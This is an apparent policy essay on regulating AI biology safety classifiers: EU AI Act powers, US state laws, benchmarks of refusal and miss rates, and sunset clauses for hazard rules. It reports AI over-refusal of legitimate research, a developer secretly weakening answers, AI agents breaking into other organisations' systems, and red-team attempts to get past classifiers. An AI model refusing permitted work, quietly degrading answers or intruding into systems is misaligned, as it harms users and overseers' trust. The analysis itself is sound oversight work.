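The Act leaves open how a developer should assess and reduce systemic risks, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow the code must show that it complies with the Act in another adequate way. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories.

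The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to ALLAI (2025), it calls for particular attention to four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each developer to give the AI Office a framework for managing risk and a report on each model. The model report covers the developer's tests, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model. Officials receive the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The developer also publishes a summary if that would help people assess or reduce the risk, but it can remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

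The code's examples of safeguards include filtered training data, trained refusal, filters on requests and answers, and access limited to vetted users. These are the four places where developers apply hazard criteria in biology. But the developer has to describe its safeguards and their limitations, which it could do without including those criteria. It might write that a classifier blocks most requests about virology and toxicology and keeps a safety margin around them, and an official could read this without learning where the boundary lies.

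Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe, or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary. The second exception could matter in biology, where few organisations have the necessary expertise and secure computers.

The evaluators should get access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. As in the voluntary reviews of Anthropic, this access does not necessarily include the classifier's rules.

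### The scientific panel

The AI Office can also consult a scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to Arab48. The Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of every AI provider, take instructions from no one and publish a declaration of their interests.

Panel members must also have expertise in AI, and so must any independent expert the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. A virologist who fully understands the work a classifier blocks but knows little about AI would not qualify. The panel may include people who know both fields, but the Act does not require it.

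The panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, but it cannot demand a developer's documents itself. The Commission decides whether to make the request. The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then investigate, but does not have to.

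An alert could draw attention to a biology classifier that misses dangerous requests. It would not suit a complaint that the classifier blocks too many harmless ones, because an alert has to concern a risk from the model.

### The first months of enforcement

Before August 2026, the European Commission depended on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to one cybersecurity model, but that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Claude Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested that model.

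The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to supply the requested information. The title of each request, "Simple request for information", could mislead, because under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, companies do not have to answer a "simple" request.

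Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Monitoring is the topic closest to a biology classifier, but there is no public evidence that the AI Office has asked any developer for its hazard criteria.

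The Commission has not named the recipients. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that they include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Both companies had already voluntarily provided documents that the AI Office reportedly found insufficient. If that is right, officials have already got further with the new powers than they did through voluntary cooperation.

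Lawyers dispute how far the powers reach, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A broad reading of the exemption could keep officials from examining a training-data filter before release, when the developer could still change it without retraining a finished model.

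On 11 October, 48 days after sending the requests, the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

### Redactions and audits in American states

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, focuses on what developers publish. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

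The five-year rule preserves evidence for a later investigation, but it does not require the developer to send the original to anyone. It also covers only what the developer removes from a document it must publish. A company that summarises its classifier in one sentence and never includes the constitution has redacted nothing, so the rule does not require it to keep old versions.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could learn more than a reader of redacted reports, but only if allowed to read and question the criteria. An audit that only checked whether a company followed its own framework would not examine where the criteria draw the boundary.

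Two California bills deal with the auditors themselves. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors.

Anthropic (2026) proposes stricter rules than California's in its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US federal government. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, question the developer about its safeguards and publish an opinion on the redactions. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic has an interest in the details of these rules because it would be subject to them, but random assignment would stop it from choosing its own evaluators, as it does now.

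Under the proposal, a developer would have to publish a new safety document if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability, but it would not have to explain a safeguard that had become much broader.

### A complaint that the boundary is too wide

Suppose a virologist in Lyon is developing a vaccine, and Claude keeps passing routine questions about growing a weakened virus to a less capable model. The virologist believes Anthropic's hazard criteria are too broad.

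The AI Office could look into refusals to answer harmless questions. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. But a complaint under the AI Act has to allege a breach of the Act, which does not require developers to answer such questions.

A company that sells laboratory software built on Claude would be in a better position, because it has an explicit right to complain to the AI Office and is entitled to enough information for a good understanding of the model's limitations. If a developer secretly weakened the model's answers, as Anthropic did in June with some questions about AI development, the company could argue that the developer had hidden a limitation. If it won, it would get an explanation, but the developer could keep weakening the same answers.

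The virologist's best legal argument may be proportionality. Under Article 56, the measures in a code of practice for managing systemic risks "shall be proportionate to the risks". A safety margin that blocks a lot of useful research and prevents very little harm looks disproportionate. However, the article guides the people who write the code and gives blocked users no rights.

Even if the AI Office agreed with the virologist, it would have trouble ordering a developer to loosen a safeguard. Under Article 93, the Commission can only ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Officials could raise the problem informally, and the developer might listen, but the Commission could not fine it for declining.

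SB 53 would help a researcher in California even less, because it covers catastrophic risks and whether developers are honest about how they manage them. A company that truthfully described an overly broad classifier would comply.

These laws make the consequences of a missed hazard worse for the developer without changing those of a needless block. In the formula for the blocking threshold, they raise the share of M that the developer takes into account but not the share of B, so the developer has a reason to block more. That may be an improvement if developers previously gave too little weight to a pandemic's victims, most of whom would be strangers to them. It is a problem if developers already block too much. Officials cannot tell which is true without examining both missed hazards and needless blocks.

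The EU has written more precise rules for another kind of hazardous content. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, and it mentions refusal training and content classification as examples. It also lists legitimate uses that fall outside the ban, including anatomical simulations and mammograms. Legislators could publish a similar list of protected research uses in biology. But the existing exceptions don't require developers to allow the listed uses, so a developer whose classifier blocked every mammogram would not be breaking the law.

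## Can error rates be published without revealing the criteria?

Regulators and researchers need a classifier's error rates to judge whether it blocks too much or too little. A developer can publish most of these safely, because an attacker who reads that a classifier blocks 1% of harmless virology questions learns almost nothing about which ones. But the rates Anthropic has published mostly count all blocks, whether correct or mistaken, and the company itself decides which requests are harmless.

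### Four ways to count mistakes

Suppose users send a model 1,000,000 requests about biology, of which 100 are hazardous. A classifier that blocks 95% of the hazardous requests and 1% of the rest would block 95 hazardous requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate: the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks | 9,999 / 999,900 | 1% |
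| False-negative rate: the share of hazardous requests that it lets through | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| Share of blocks that are mistaken | 9,999 / 10,094 | 99.1% |
| Share of traffic blocked | 10,094 / 1,000,000 | 1.01% |

Harmless requests outnumber hazardous ones by about 10,000 to 1, so a developer could correctly report that its classifier blocks only 1% of harmless requests while a critic correctly reports that 99% of its blocks are mistaken. Even if the developer cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the classifier would make about 1,000 mistaken blocks and 95 correct ones per million requests, so 91% of its blocks would be mistaken. A large share of mistaken blocks is normal when the hazard is rare, and is not in itself evidence that the safety margin is too wide.

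The share of traffic blocked is the easiest of these to measure, because nobody has to judge any request, but it is nearly useless for detecting misses. A classifier that caught none of the 100 hazardous requests would still block 9,999 harmless ones, or 1.00% of the traffic instead of 1.01%. When hazardous requests are this rare, though, the share of traffic blocked does give an approximate upper limit on the average false-positive rate.

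An average can also hide one badly affected field. Suppose a classifier blocks 600 of 1,000 virology requests and 400 of the other 999,000 requests. It blocks only 0.1% of all requests, but 60% of those in virology and 0.04% of the rest.

A June 2026 test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found a similar pattern. The tester took 15 multiple-choice exam questions from each of eight subjects and gave all 120 to Claude Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Without those three subjects, the overall rate would have been 57%, so it depended on the tester's choice of subjects. The test is small and anonymous, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

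### The figures that Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's earliest figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced its method of training classifiers from written rules. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations with free and paying users, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The paper treats all of these as over-refusals. Most probably were, since few users ask about weapons, but the figure also includes any added refusals that were correct.

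*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design, which Anthropic ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with the earlier 0.38%, which would be a fall of almost nine-tenths, but the two rates are not comparable because the earlier one counts conversations, each of which can contain many queries. The paper also reports a production rate of 0.073% for its own version of the older design, and the new rate is about a third lower than that.

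The paper calls this an improvement in the false-positive rate, although it doesn't report that anyone checked which of the flagged queries were harmless. The average rate is still at most 0.05%, which is reassuring for most users. It is not very reassuring for biologists, because the paper gives no breakdown by field. The paper reports that one component flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a conventional classifier did, but not how often.

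Cunningham and colleagues report more about misses than Anthropic's product announcements do. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the final system, in about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious weakness. This measures how hard it is to find a method that works on many hazardous questions, not the share of hazardous requests that get through. An experiment in the paper comes closer to a false-negative rate. It used about 7,000 recorded attempts to get round safeguards, and the best version of one component let through about 1.4%. A language model judged which answers were harmful, and the attempts covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological ones.

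These classifiers targeted weapons, whereas those on Fable 5 cover whole areas of science. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that the new safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, based on early data. That figure combines biology and chemistry with cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities, with no separate share for biology. Most people use Claude for other things, so the figure could be below 5% even if the safeguards blocked nearly every biologist. Outside testers who chose their own questions got very different results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly in science, while Vals AI reported nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions.

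Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and political or social bias. These rates don't cover the biology classifier, which is a separate system that triggers on topics, and the launch announcement gives no rate of missed requests for it.

Anthropic announced in August that biology fallbacks had fallen 85% after it rewrote its rules, but it gave neither the starting nor the finishing level. In the worked example, the classifier blocked 10,094 requests, and an 85% cut would leave about 1,514. If 95 of those were correct blocks and 1,419 were mistaken, the update did no harm to security. If 40 were correct and 1,474 were mistaken, the classifier now misses 60 of the 100 hazardous requests instead of 5. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and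 dual-use content. It could have given a percentage instead of "generally" without describing any of the requests.

*RefusalBench* (2026) reports that AI developers now compete on claims of fewer false refusals, and that these claims rest on "no shared evidence base" for scientific tasks.

### Two outside tests

SecureBio, which tests models for several developers, has built a shared test called BioTIER. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 questions (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). Each question went through three rounds of review, and the reviewers had to agree before it entered the test.

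- 249 questions concern knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. The experts think models should refuse these for almost everyone.
- 149 concern dual-use research. Models should refuse these for the general public but answer them for verified scientists.
- 144 concern harmless biology, including harmless questions about alarming subjects. Models should always answer these.

The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times, and three other language models voted on whether each response was a refusal. The share of hazardous and dual-use questions that a model refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. It therefore had a false-negative rate of 3.6% and a false-positive rate of 23.7% by BioTIER's labels. Its mistaken refusals clustered in the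 harmless questions closest to the boundary, which the experts had deliberately included. A typical user asks fewer such questions and would see fewer mistakes.

The results also changed quickly. When the researchers repeated the test on four models on 2 July, a few weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous and dual-use questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Grok 4.20 also became more permissive, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. The share of harmless questions answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Gemini's case is evidence that a developer can block more hazardous requests without blocking many more harmless ones.

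Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that BioTIER uses single questions in English, includes no attempts to get round the safeguards, and does not check whether an answer would have been accurate enough to help anyone. Several AI companies and two philanthropic funders helped pay for it, although the paper says that no funder influenced the questions or the analysis. The test may also be easier than real life because the experts had to agree, so questions that divided them presumably had to be rewritten or dropped.

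At least one developer already reports its score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's hazardous and dual-use questions, which put it second among 13 models. The percentage is more informative than the rank, because Beam failed to refuse about 35% of the questions and eight Claude models in SecureBio's own comparison refused more than 90%.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests longer tasks, in which a model works as an agent with data files and software. It includes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard in the data. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks, and the researchers ran them three times on each of 16 combinations of model and agent software, none of which used Fable 5. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous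 ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

Most refusals came from the developers' automated filters, before the model could reason about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to words such as "pathogen" more than to the underlying biology. That is plausible, but the study's design exaggerates the effect. The routine tasks are full of alarming words, and the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid them, so a filter that reacts to words was bound to do badly. Real attackers may be less careful about their wording. RefusalBench isolates the cause better because it keeps the wording of a task constant and changes only the biological target.

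*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* comes from researchers at LatchBio and American Wetware, two companies with a practical interest in fewer refusals. In it, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

### Who decides what is harmless?

BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal seem to disagree about how often models refuse legitimate work, but much of the difference comes from the labels. BioTIER counts a refusal as correct when an anonymous user asks for detailed help with dual-use research. BioSecBench-Refusal takes its routine tasks, many of which have a dual-use character, from published papers and counts a refusal as an obstacle to legitimate research. Its designers acknowledge that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that refusing some of them may be reasonable.

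Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate on BioTIER depends heavily on which questions count as legitimate. The rate is 23.7% on the 144 harmless questions. For a verified scientist, the 149 dual-use questions should also count as legitimate. The model failed to refuse only about 14 of the 398 hazardous and dual-use questions, so it must have refused at least 134 of the dual-use ones. Including the dual-use questions raises the false-positive rate to between 57% and 63%, even though the model's answers are the same.

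A developer that writes the rules and also labels the mistakes can lower its error rate by changing what counts as a mistake. In its August announcement, Anthropic defined a false positive as a block on content that it considers out of scope, and it put virology and molecular design in scope. Under that definition, sending a virologist's vaccine question to a weaker model counts as a correct block. If 1,000 blocks consisted of 300 school or medical questions, 600 requests from professional virologists and 100 hazardous requests, Anthropic would count 300 mistakes, while a virologist might count 900.

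Anthropic's own use of "false positive" also varies. In August it applied the term to harmless requests inside the deliberate safety margin. In a later document on Fable 5.1 that discusses cybersecurity, it defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, that definition excludes everything in the safety margin, because the company intends to block it. Under this definition, a company could block more harmless requests by widening its margin and report no new false positives.

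Independent labels reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because experts also disagree. The biosecurity board that split 12 to 6 over a bird flu paper would presumably have split over a chatbot's answer about the same virus. An outside body should therefore publish how often its labellers disagreed alongside the error rate.

### What detailed figures could give away

Publishing error rates becomes more dangerous as the figures become more detailed. If a developer published its misses for dozens of narrow topics, an attacker could see where the classifier was weakest. Changes in those figures after an update could reveal which rules the developer had loosened. Small counts could also expose a customer, because a single laboratory may have sent every request about an obscure organism.

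Figures on how often a classifier blocks harmless requests are less sensitive than figures on how often it misses harmful ones. The blocked users already know about the needless blocks, and an attacker gains little from learning that a classifier often stops questions about plant genetics.

Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every question in one of the most dangerous themes, which accounted for 42–45% of the mistakes by the four most cautious models. The paper reports these numbers but calls the theme only "CA-1", so readers learn that the industry shares a serious weakness, and how large it is, without learning what to ask about.

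The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends publishing the general method and main findings of a biological safety test, sharing detailed methods with trusted experts, and limiting knowledge of specific weaknesses to the parties who can fix them. Those weaknesses can be shared more widely after they are fixed or after a set period, such as 12 months. If applied to classifiers, this scheme would have a developer publish the overall miss rate but keep the rate for a narrow topic private until it had fixed the weakness.

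### How to publish the rates safely

Reporting error rates by broad category removes most of the risk. A developer could report needless blocks separately for school biology, clinical medicine, virology, toxicology and molecular design, since Anthropic already names most of these subjects in public. The virologists in the earlier example would then see the 60% that the average hid. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly calls on developers to use shared tests, break down results by category of biological risk and report false positives on harmless prompts. It also calls for separate figures for each major way of offering a model. Rates from Anthropic's public apps alone, for instance, would not have shown the eleven months when its classifiers did not run on its feedback platforms.

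A minimum count protects individual users and prevents misleading percentages. The developer could publish a rate only for categories with at least 1,000 requests and merge the smaller ones. It would have to merge them so that nobody could find a small category's count by subtraction. For example, if it reported 1,000 blocks in total and 997 in the categories it listed, anyone could work out that a single hidden category had three.

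The developer could delay its figures on misses until it had repaired the weakness they revealed. A fixed delay of 12 months would make the figures too old for the public to act on, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5 twice in five months. Figures on needless blocks need little or no delay. Publishing them promptly would give the developer's staff a reason to care about needless blocks, because outsiders could ask about a rise as they would about a missed hazard.

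To measure a classifier's misses, testers must send it requests known to be hazardous, because such requests are too rare in real traffic for a random sample to find reliably. A third party can hold the test requests and publish only the score. SecureBio gives BioTIER's questions to developers and verified researchers on request but withholds some, as it does with its other tests. LatchBio and American Wetware have published two of their 107 tasks and restrict access to the rest.

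Running a hidden test exposes its questions to the developer, because they pass through the developer's computers. The third party therefore needs to replace some questions each time, and a contract should forbid the developer from training on them. The score also depends on the exact system tested. NTI (2026) runs a working group on making biological test results comparable, and it counts the safeguards, software tools and settings as part of that system. A published error rate should therefore come with the date and the classifier version. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drafted a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, with advice from 23 experts, and a standard for classifier errors could follow the same form.

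Outside biologists could estimate how often the classifier blocks harmless requests by relabelling a sample of real traffic. They would receive blocked and allowed requests mixed together, with names removed, and would judge each one without knowing what the classifier had done. If they judged 360 of 400 randomly chosen blocked requests harmless, about 90% of all blocks would be mistaken, give or take three percentage points. Multiplying that by the share of traffic blocked closely estimates the false-positive rate, because nearly all requests are harmless. If the classifier blocked 1.01% of traffic, the estimate would be about 0.9%. Reviewing the 400 blocked requests would take 100 hours of work if three biologists each spent five minutes on every request.

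The biologists could then read the confidential rules and label the same requests again according to those rules. Suppose they had judged 360 of the 400 blocks to be mistaken, but only 80 of those were mistaken under the developer's rules. The other 280 would be needless blocks that the rules require, so training the classifier better would not remove them. The developer could publish all three numbers without quoting a rule.

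Anthropic has the records for such an exercise. It keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days and says it uses the data partly to find and reduce false positives. The biologists would have to sample the requests at least every 30 days, before Anthropic deletes them.

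## Can confidential criteria be made to expire?

A published error rate can show that a developer's rules block too much harmless research, but the developer can still leave the rules unchanged. A deadline would make the developer reconsider them. Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. Some laws also require whoever renews the rule to find that it is still necessary. A scheduled review is weaker, because the rule stays in force if the reviewer changes nothing.

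### Government secrets after 25 years

Under Executive Order 13526, classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency can keep information classified longer if it fits one of nine exemptions, but the panel that hears declassification appeals can reject the agency's claim. Most exempt information loses its protection after 50 years. The main exceptions are the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

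President Clinton introduced automatic declassification in 1995 and gave agencies five years to go through their old files. They were not ready in time, and Clinton and later President George W. Bush postponed the deadline until the end of 2006. Even so, the deadline put the burden on the agencies, since the old files of an agency that did nothing would be declassified. That burden is probably one reason they now assign so many staff to declassification.

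One of the nine exemptions covers information that would help someone develop, produce or use a weapon of mass destruction. If an AI developer's detailed biology rules were government secrets, they would probably qualify. The order is evidently based on the view that some hazards outlast any reasonable expiry date.

### Patent secrecy orders

When the head of an interested US agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must impose a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). The inventor cannot get a patent while the order is in force. In peacetime, each order lasts a year and can be renewed only if the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy.

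As written, this test is demanding. The Federation of American Scientists collects the Patent Office's figures in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which gives the following totals.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

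Agencies ended 81 orders in five years, or about 16 a year. At that rate they would need about 400 years to end the orders now in force. Some of these inventions may well deserve lasting secrecy, so a high renewal rate does not prove that nobody reconsidered the orders. But in 2021 the agencies reviewed nearly 6,000 orders and found none they could drop.

The agency that asked for a secrecy order also decides whether it is still necessary, and does not have to persuade an outsider or publish a reason. The government has not released its current criteria for imposing these orders, according to FAS. Under these terms, a yearly renewal probably requires little more than an official's signature.

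### A temporary export control

In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed a temporary control on software that uses AI to analyse satellite and aerial images. Mayer Brown suggested this kind of control for AI models after the Fable 5 directive. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2020), the control would last one year, and the software would then drop to the lowest level of control unless the government extended the temporary control or wrote a permanent one. To extend it, the government also had to propose that other countries adopt the same control.

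BIS extended the control in January 2021 and again a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022). Those were the only two extensions the regulations ordinarily allow. The Under Secretary who runs BIS could extend the control further only by finding that doing so served national security or foreign policy (Export Compliance Daily, 2022).

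BIS extended the control twice and labelled the second extension a "technical amendment", which does not suggest much rethinking. Still, BIS had to announce each extension publicly, and the conditions for extension became stricter after the third year, whereas a patent secrecy order gets no harder to renew over time.

### Reviews without an expiry date

Agencies that classify information must review their classification guides at least every five years (ISOO (2023)). They did so in 2012, 2017 and 2022. In the latest round, the Pentagon collected reports from 44 of its components and cut its number of guides by 15%, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review*. This reduction may be less of a change than it seems, because an office can cancel an obsolete guide or merge two without making anything public. The Department of State (2022)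 reported that its review had not added or removed any major category of classified information.

Yet in 2024 ISOO's inspectors found eight of nine guides deficient, and an attentive reviewer should have noticed the more basic faults two years earlier. The agencies had reviewed their own guides, and a poor review would not have caused any guide to lapse.

The review of the select agent list of dangerous pathogens and toxins led to larger changes. In December 2024 the government removed five agents, effective the following month (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, 2024). Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. The others were African horse sickness virus and a mildew that attacks maize. APHIS (2024), the Agriculture Department's inspection service, said that lifting the restrictions on them would greatly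 advance research on vaccines and diagnostics.

Here the government weighed the harm of a needless restriction and acted on it. Because the list is public, researchers who work on *Brucella* could see which entry restricted their work and argue against it. The agencies also had to propose the change openly and invite comments. A researcher blocked by a confidential rule is much less able to challenge it.

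The review was slow, though. The law requires one every two years, but the docket number of APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) dates from 2019. The government proposed the removals in January 2024 and finalized them almost eleven months later. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) left other proposed changes to the regulations for a separate rule. The list stayed in force while the review was late, so the restrictions on *Brucella* research continued.

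### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702, which lets the US government collect foreigners' communications from American companies, has had an expiry date since Congress created it in 2008. In December 2012, Congress renewed it for five years without changes. Six months later, Edward Snowden's leaks showed the public how the programme worked, and the renewals of 2018 and 2024 both added restrictions. The expiry date existed before and after the leaks, so better information seems to have led to the restrictions.

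The 2024 renewal turned the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data into law. The FBI reported 119,383 of these searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The deadline may explain part of the drop, because the FBI had good reason to cut its searches before Congress voted. But the 2025 figure could be too low, because the FBI may not have counted the use of the filters that the surveillance court objected to in March 2026.

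*House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (Kim, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the House rejected a five-year renewal of Section 702 with some changes, and that 20 Republicans then helped to block an 18-month renewal without changes. Congress passed two short extensions. The main dispute was whether agents should need a court's approval to search for an American's messages. The House passed a milder bill that would require government lawyers to approve each search and agents to justify it in writing. *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (KIOS, 2026) called that bill dead on arrival in the Senate because it also contained an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. On 11 June the House voted down another short extension by 218 to 198, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

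So the deadline made Congress argue about the substance, which the yearly renewals of patent secrecy have never done in public. It also gave leverage to people with other demands. IBTimes UK reports that Democrats opposed the June extension over their objections to the acting intelligence director, and that President Trump has since tied renewal to his elections bill.

Lawmakers also lacked some of the evidence. Eight days after the surveillance court's critical ruling, the government credited the FBI in a fact sheet with 98.9% compliance in its searches for Americans' data. None of the seven fact sheets it issued that month mentioned the ruling. A developer that wanted to renew a biology rule could also leave out unfavorable evidence, which is a reason to let a reviewer search the records.

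The lapse has changed little so far, because collection can continue until the court's last approval expires in March 2027. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. After March, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Until then, lawmakers can refuse a renewal they dislike without immediately losing the intelligence, but they can also put off a decision.

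In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reported in November that supporters wanted to attach the renewal of the warrantless spying power to the annual defence bill. Civil liberties groups object that Congress would then renew the power without a separate vote on court approval. If that happens, renewal could become routine again.

### How long should an AI rule last?

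A two-year term would be far too long for a biology classifier, since a rule written for the launch of Fable 5 might not reach its first deadline until several models later. A term of about three months would fit better and would match the shortest interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports.

Rules written in a hurry could have an even shorter term. Anthropic announced narrower rules for Fable 5 after 59 days, although nothing required it to. If the launch rules had expired after 60 days, Anthropic would also have had to justify the blocks it kept on virology and molecular design.

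But letting a rule lapse could release something dangerous. The reasoning behind the blocking threshold in an earlier section applies here. Let q be the probability that a rule is still needed when it reaches its deadline unreviewed. Dropping the rule has an expected loss of q times the loss from removing a necessary rule. Keeping it has an expected loss of (1 − q) times the loss from retaining a needless one. If the first loss is 1,000 times the second, a lapse is the better default only when q is below about 0.1%. If the second loss is four times the first, as might be true of a rule that blocks school biology, a lapse is better whenever q is below 80%.

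This calculation leaves out the deadline's effect on the developer's staff, who are less likely to neglect a rule that is about to disappear. That makes the case for expiry somewhat stronger, but hardly strong enough for a rule about making a virus more transmissible, which should stay in force until someone decides to remove it. The deliberate safety margin is a better candidate for expiry, because Anthropic describes the requests in it as very likely benign.

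A rule can also lapse in stages. When Section 702's last court approval runs out, the government can still ask for individual orders. An expired virology rule could stop applying to vetted scientists but continue to block everyone else. A training-data filter cannot lapse in this way, since the finished model never learned the missing material. The developer could instead agree to justify the filter again before using it on its next model.

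### Dates compared with triggers

A calendar date is useful because everyone can tell when it has arrived, so an outsider who has never read a rule can still ask whether the developer reviewed it on time. But the date may come months after the facts have changed, as happened when ordinary office machines overtook the export thresholds for computers.

A review could begin with each new model instead. A more capable model may give an attacker more help, and a better fallback model reduces what a blocked researcher loses, so a release can change both the risk of allowing a request and the harm of blocking it. However, Anthropic's August update would not have triggered a review, because it changed the boundary without a new model. A launch is also a bad time for careful review, since staff are busy and every week of delay costs money. The developer could therefore launch with temporary rules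 and complete the review within 60 days.

A new publication can be as important a reason to review a criterion as a new model. Blocking an explanation of a method prevents less harm once a journal has published it, and a paper that reveals an unexpected danger in a common technique may call for a stricter rule. The outbreak exception proposed for the Biosecurity Data Levels is a similar trigger. However, somebody has to follow the literature and decide which papers count, and a developer that does this alone could overlook inconvenient ones.

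A measured rise in false positives is harder to dispute if outsiders label the requests. Suppose biologists send the classifier 400 harmless virology questions each quarter, and it blocks 40 of them (10%) in one quarter and 60 (15%) in the next. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time, so a rule that triggers a review after a rise of five percentage points would seldom do so by accident. A one-point threshold would need many more questions to be as reliable.

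A trigger that responds only to a rise in the share of harmless questions blocked would miss rules that were too broad from the beginning. A classifier that blocks 60% of harmless virology questions every quarter would never set it off, so there should also be a fixed limit on that share. The biologists should test hazardous questions as well, since a developer could otherwise stay under the limit by letting more questions of both kinds through.

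These triggers cover different failures. A developer could adopt all of them, set a review date as well, and review each rule at whichever comes first. The date would ensure a review even if something changed that nobody had thought to measure.

### Making renewal more than a signature

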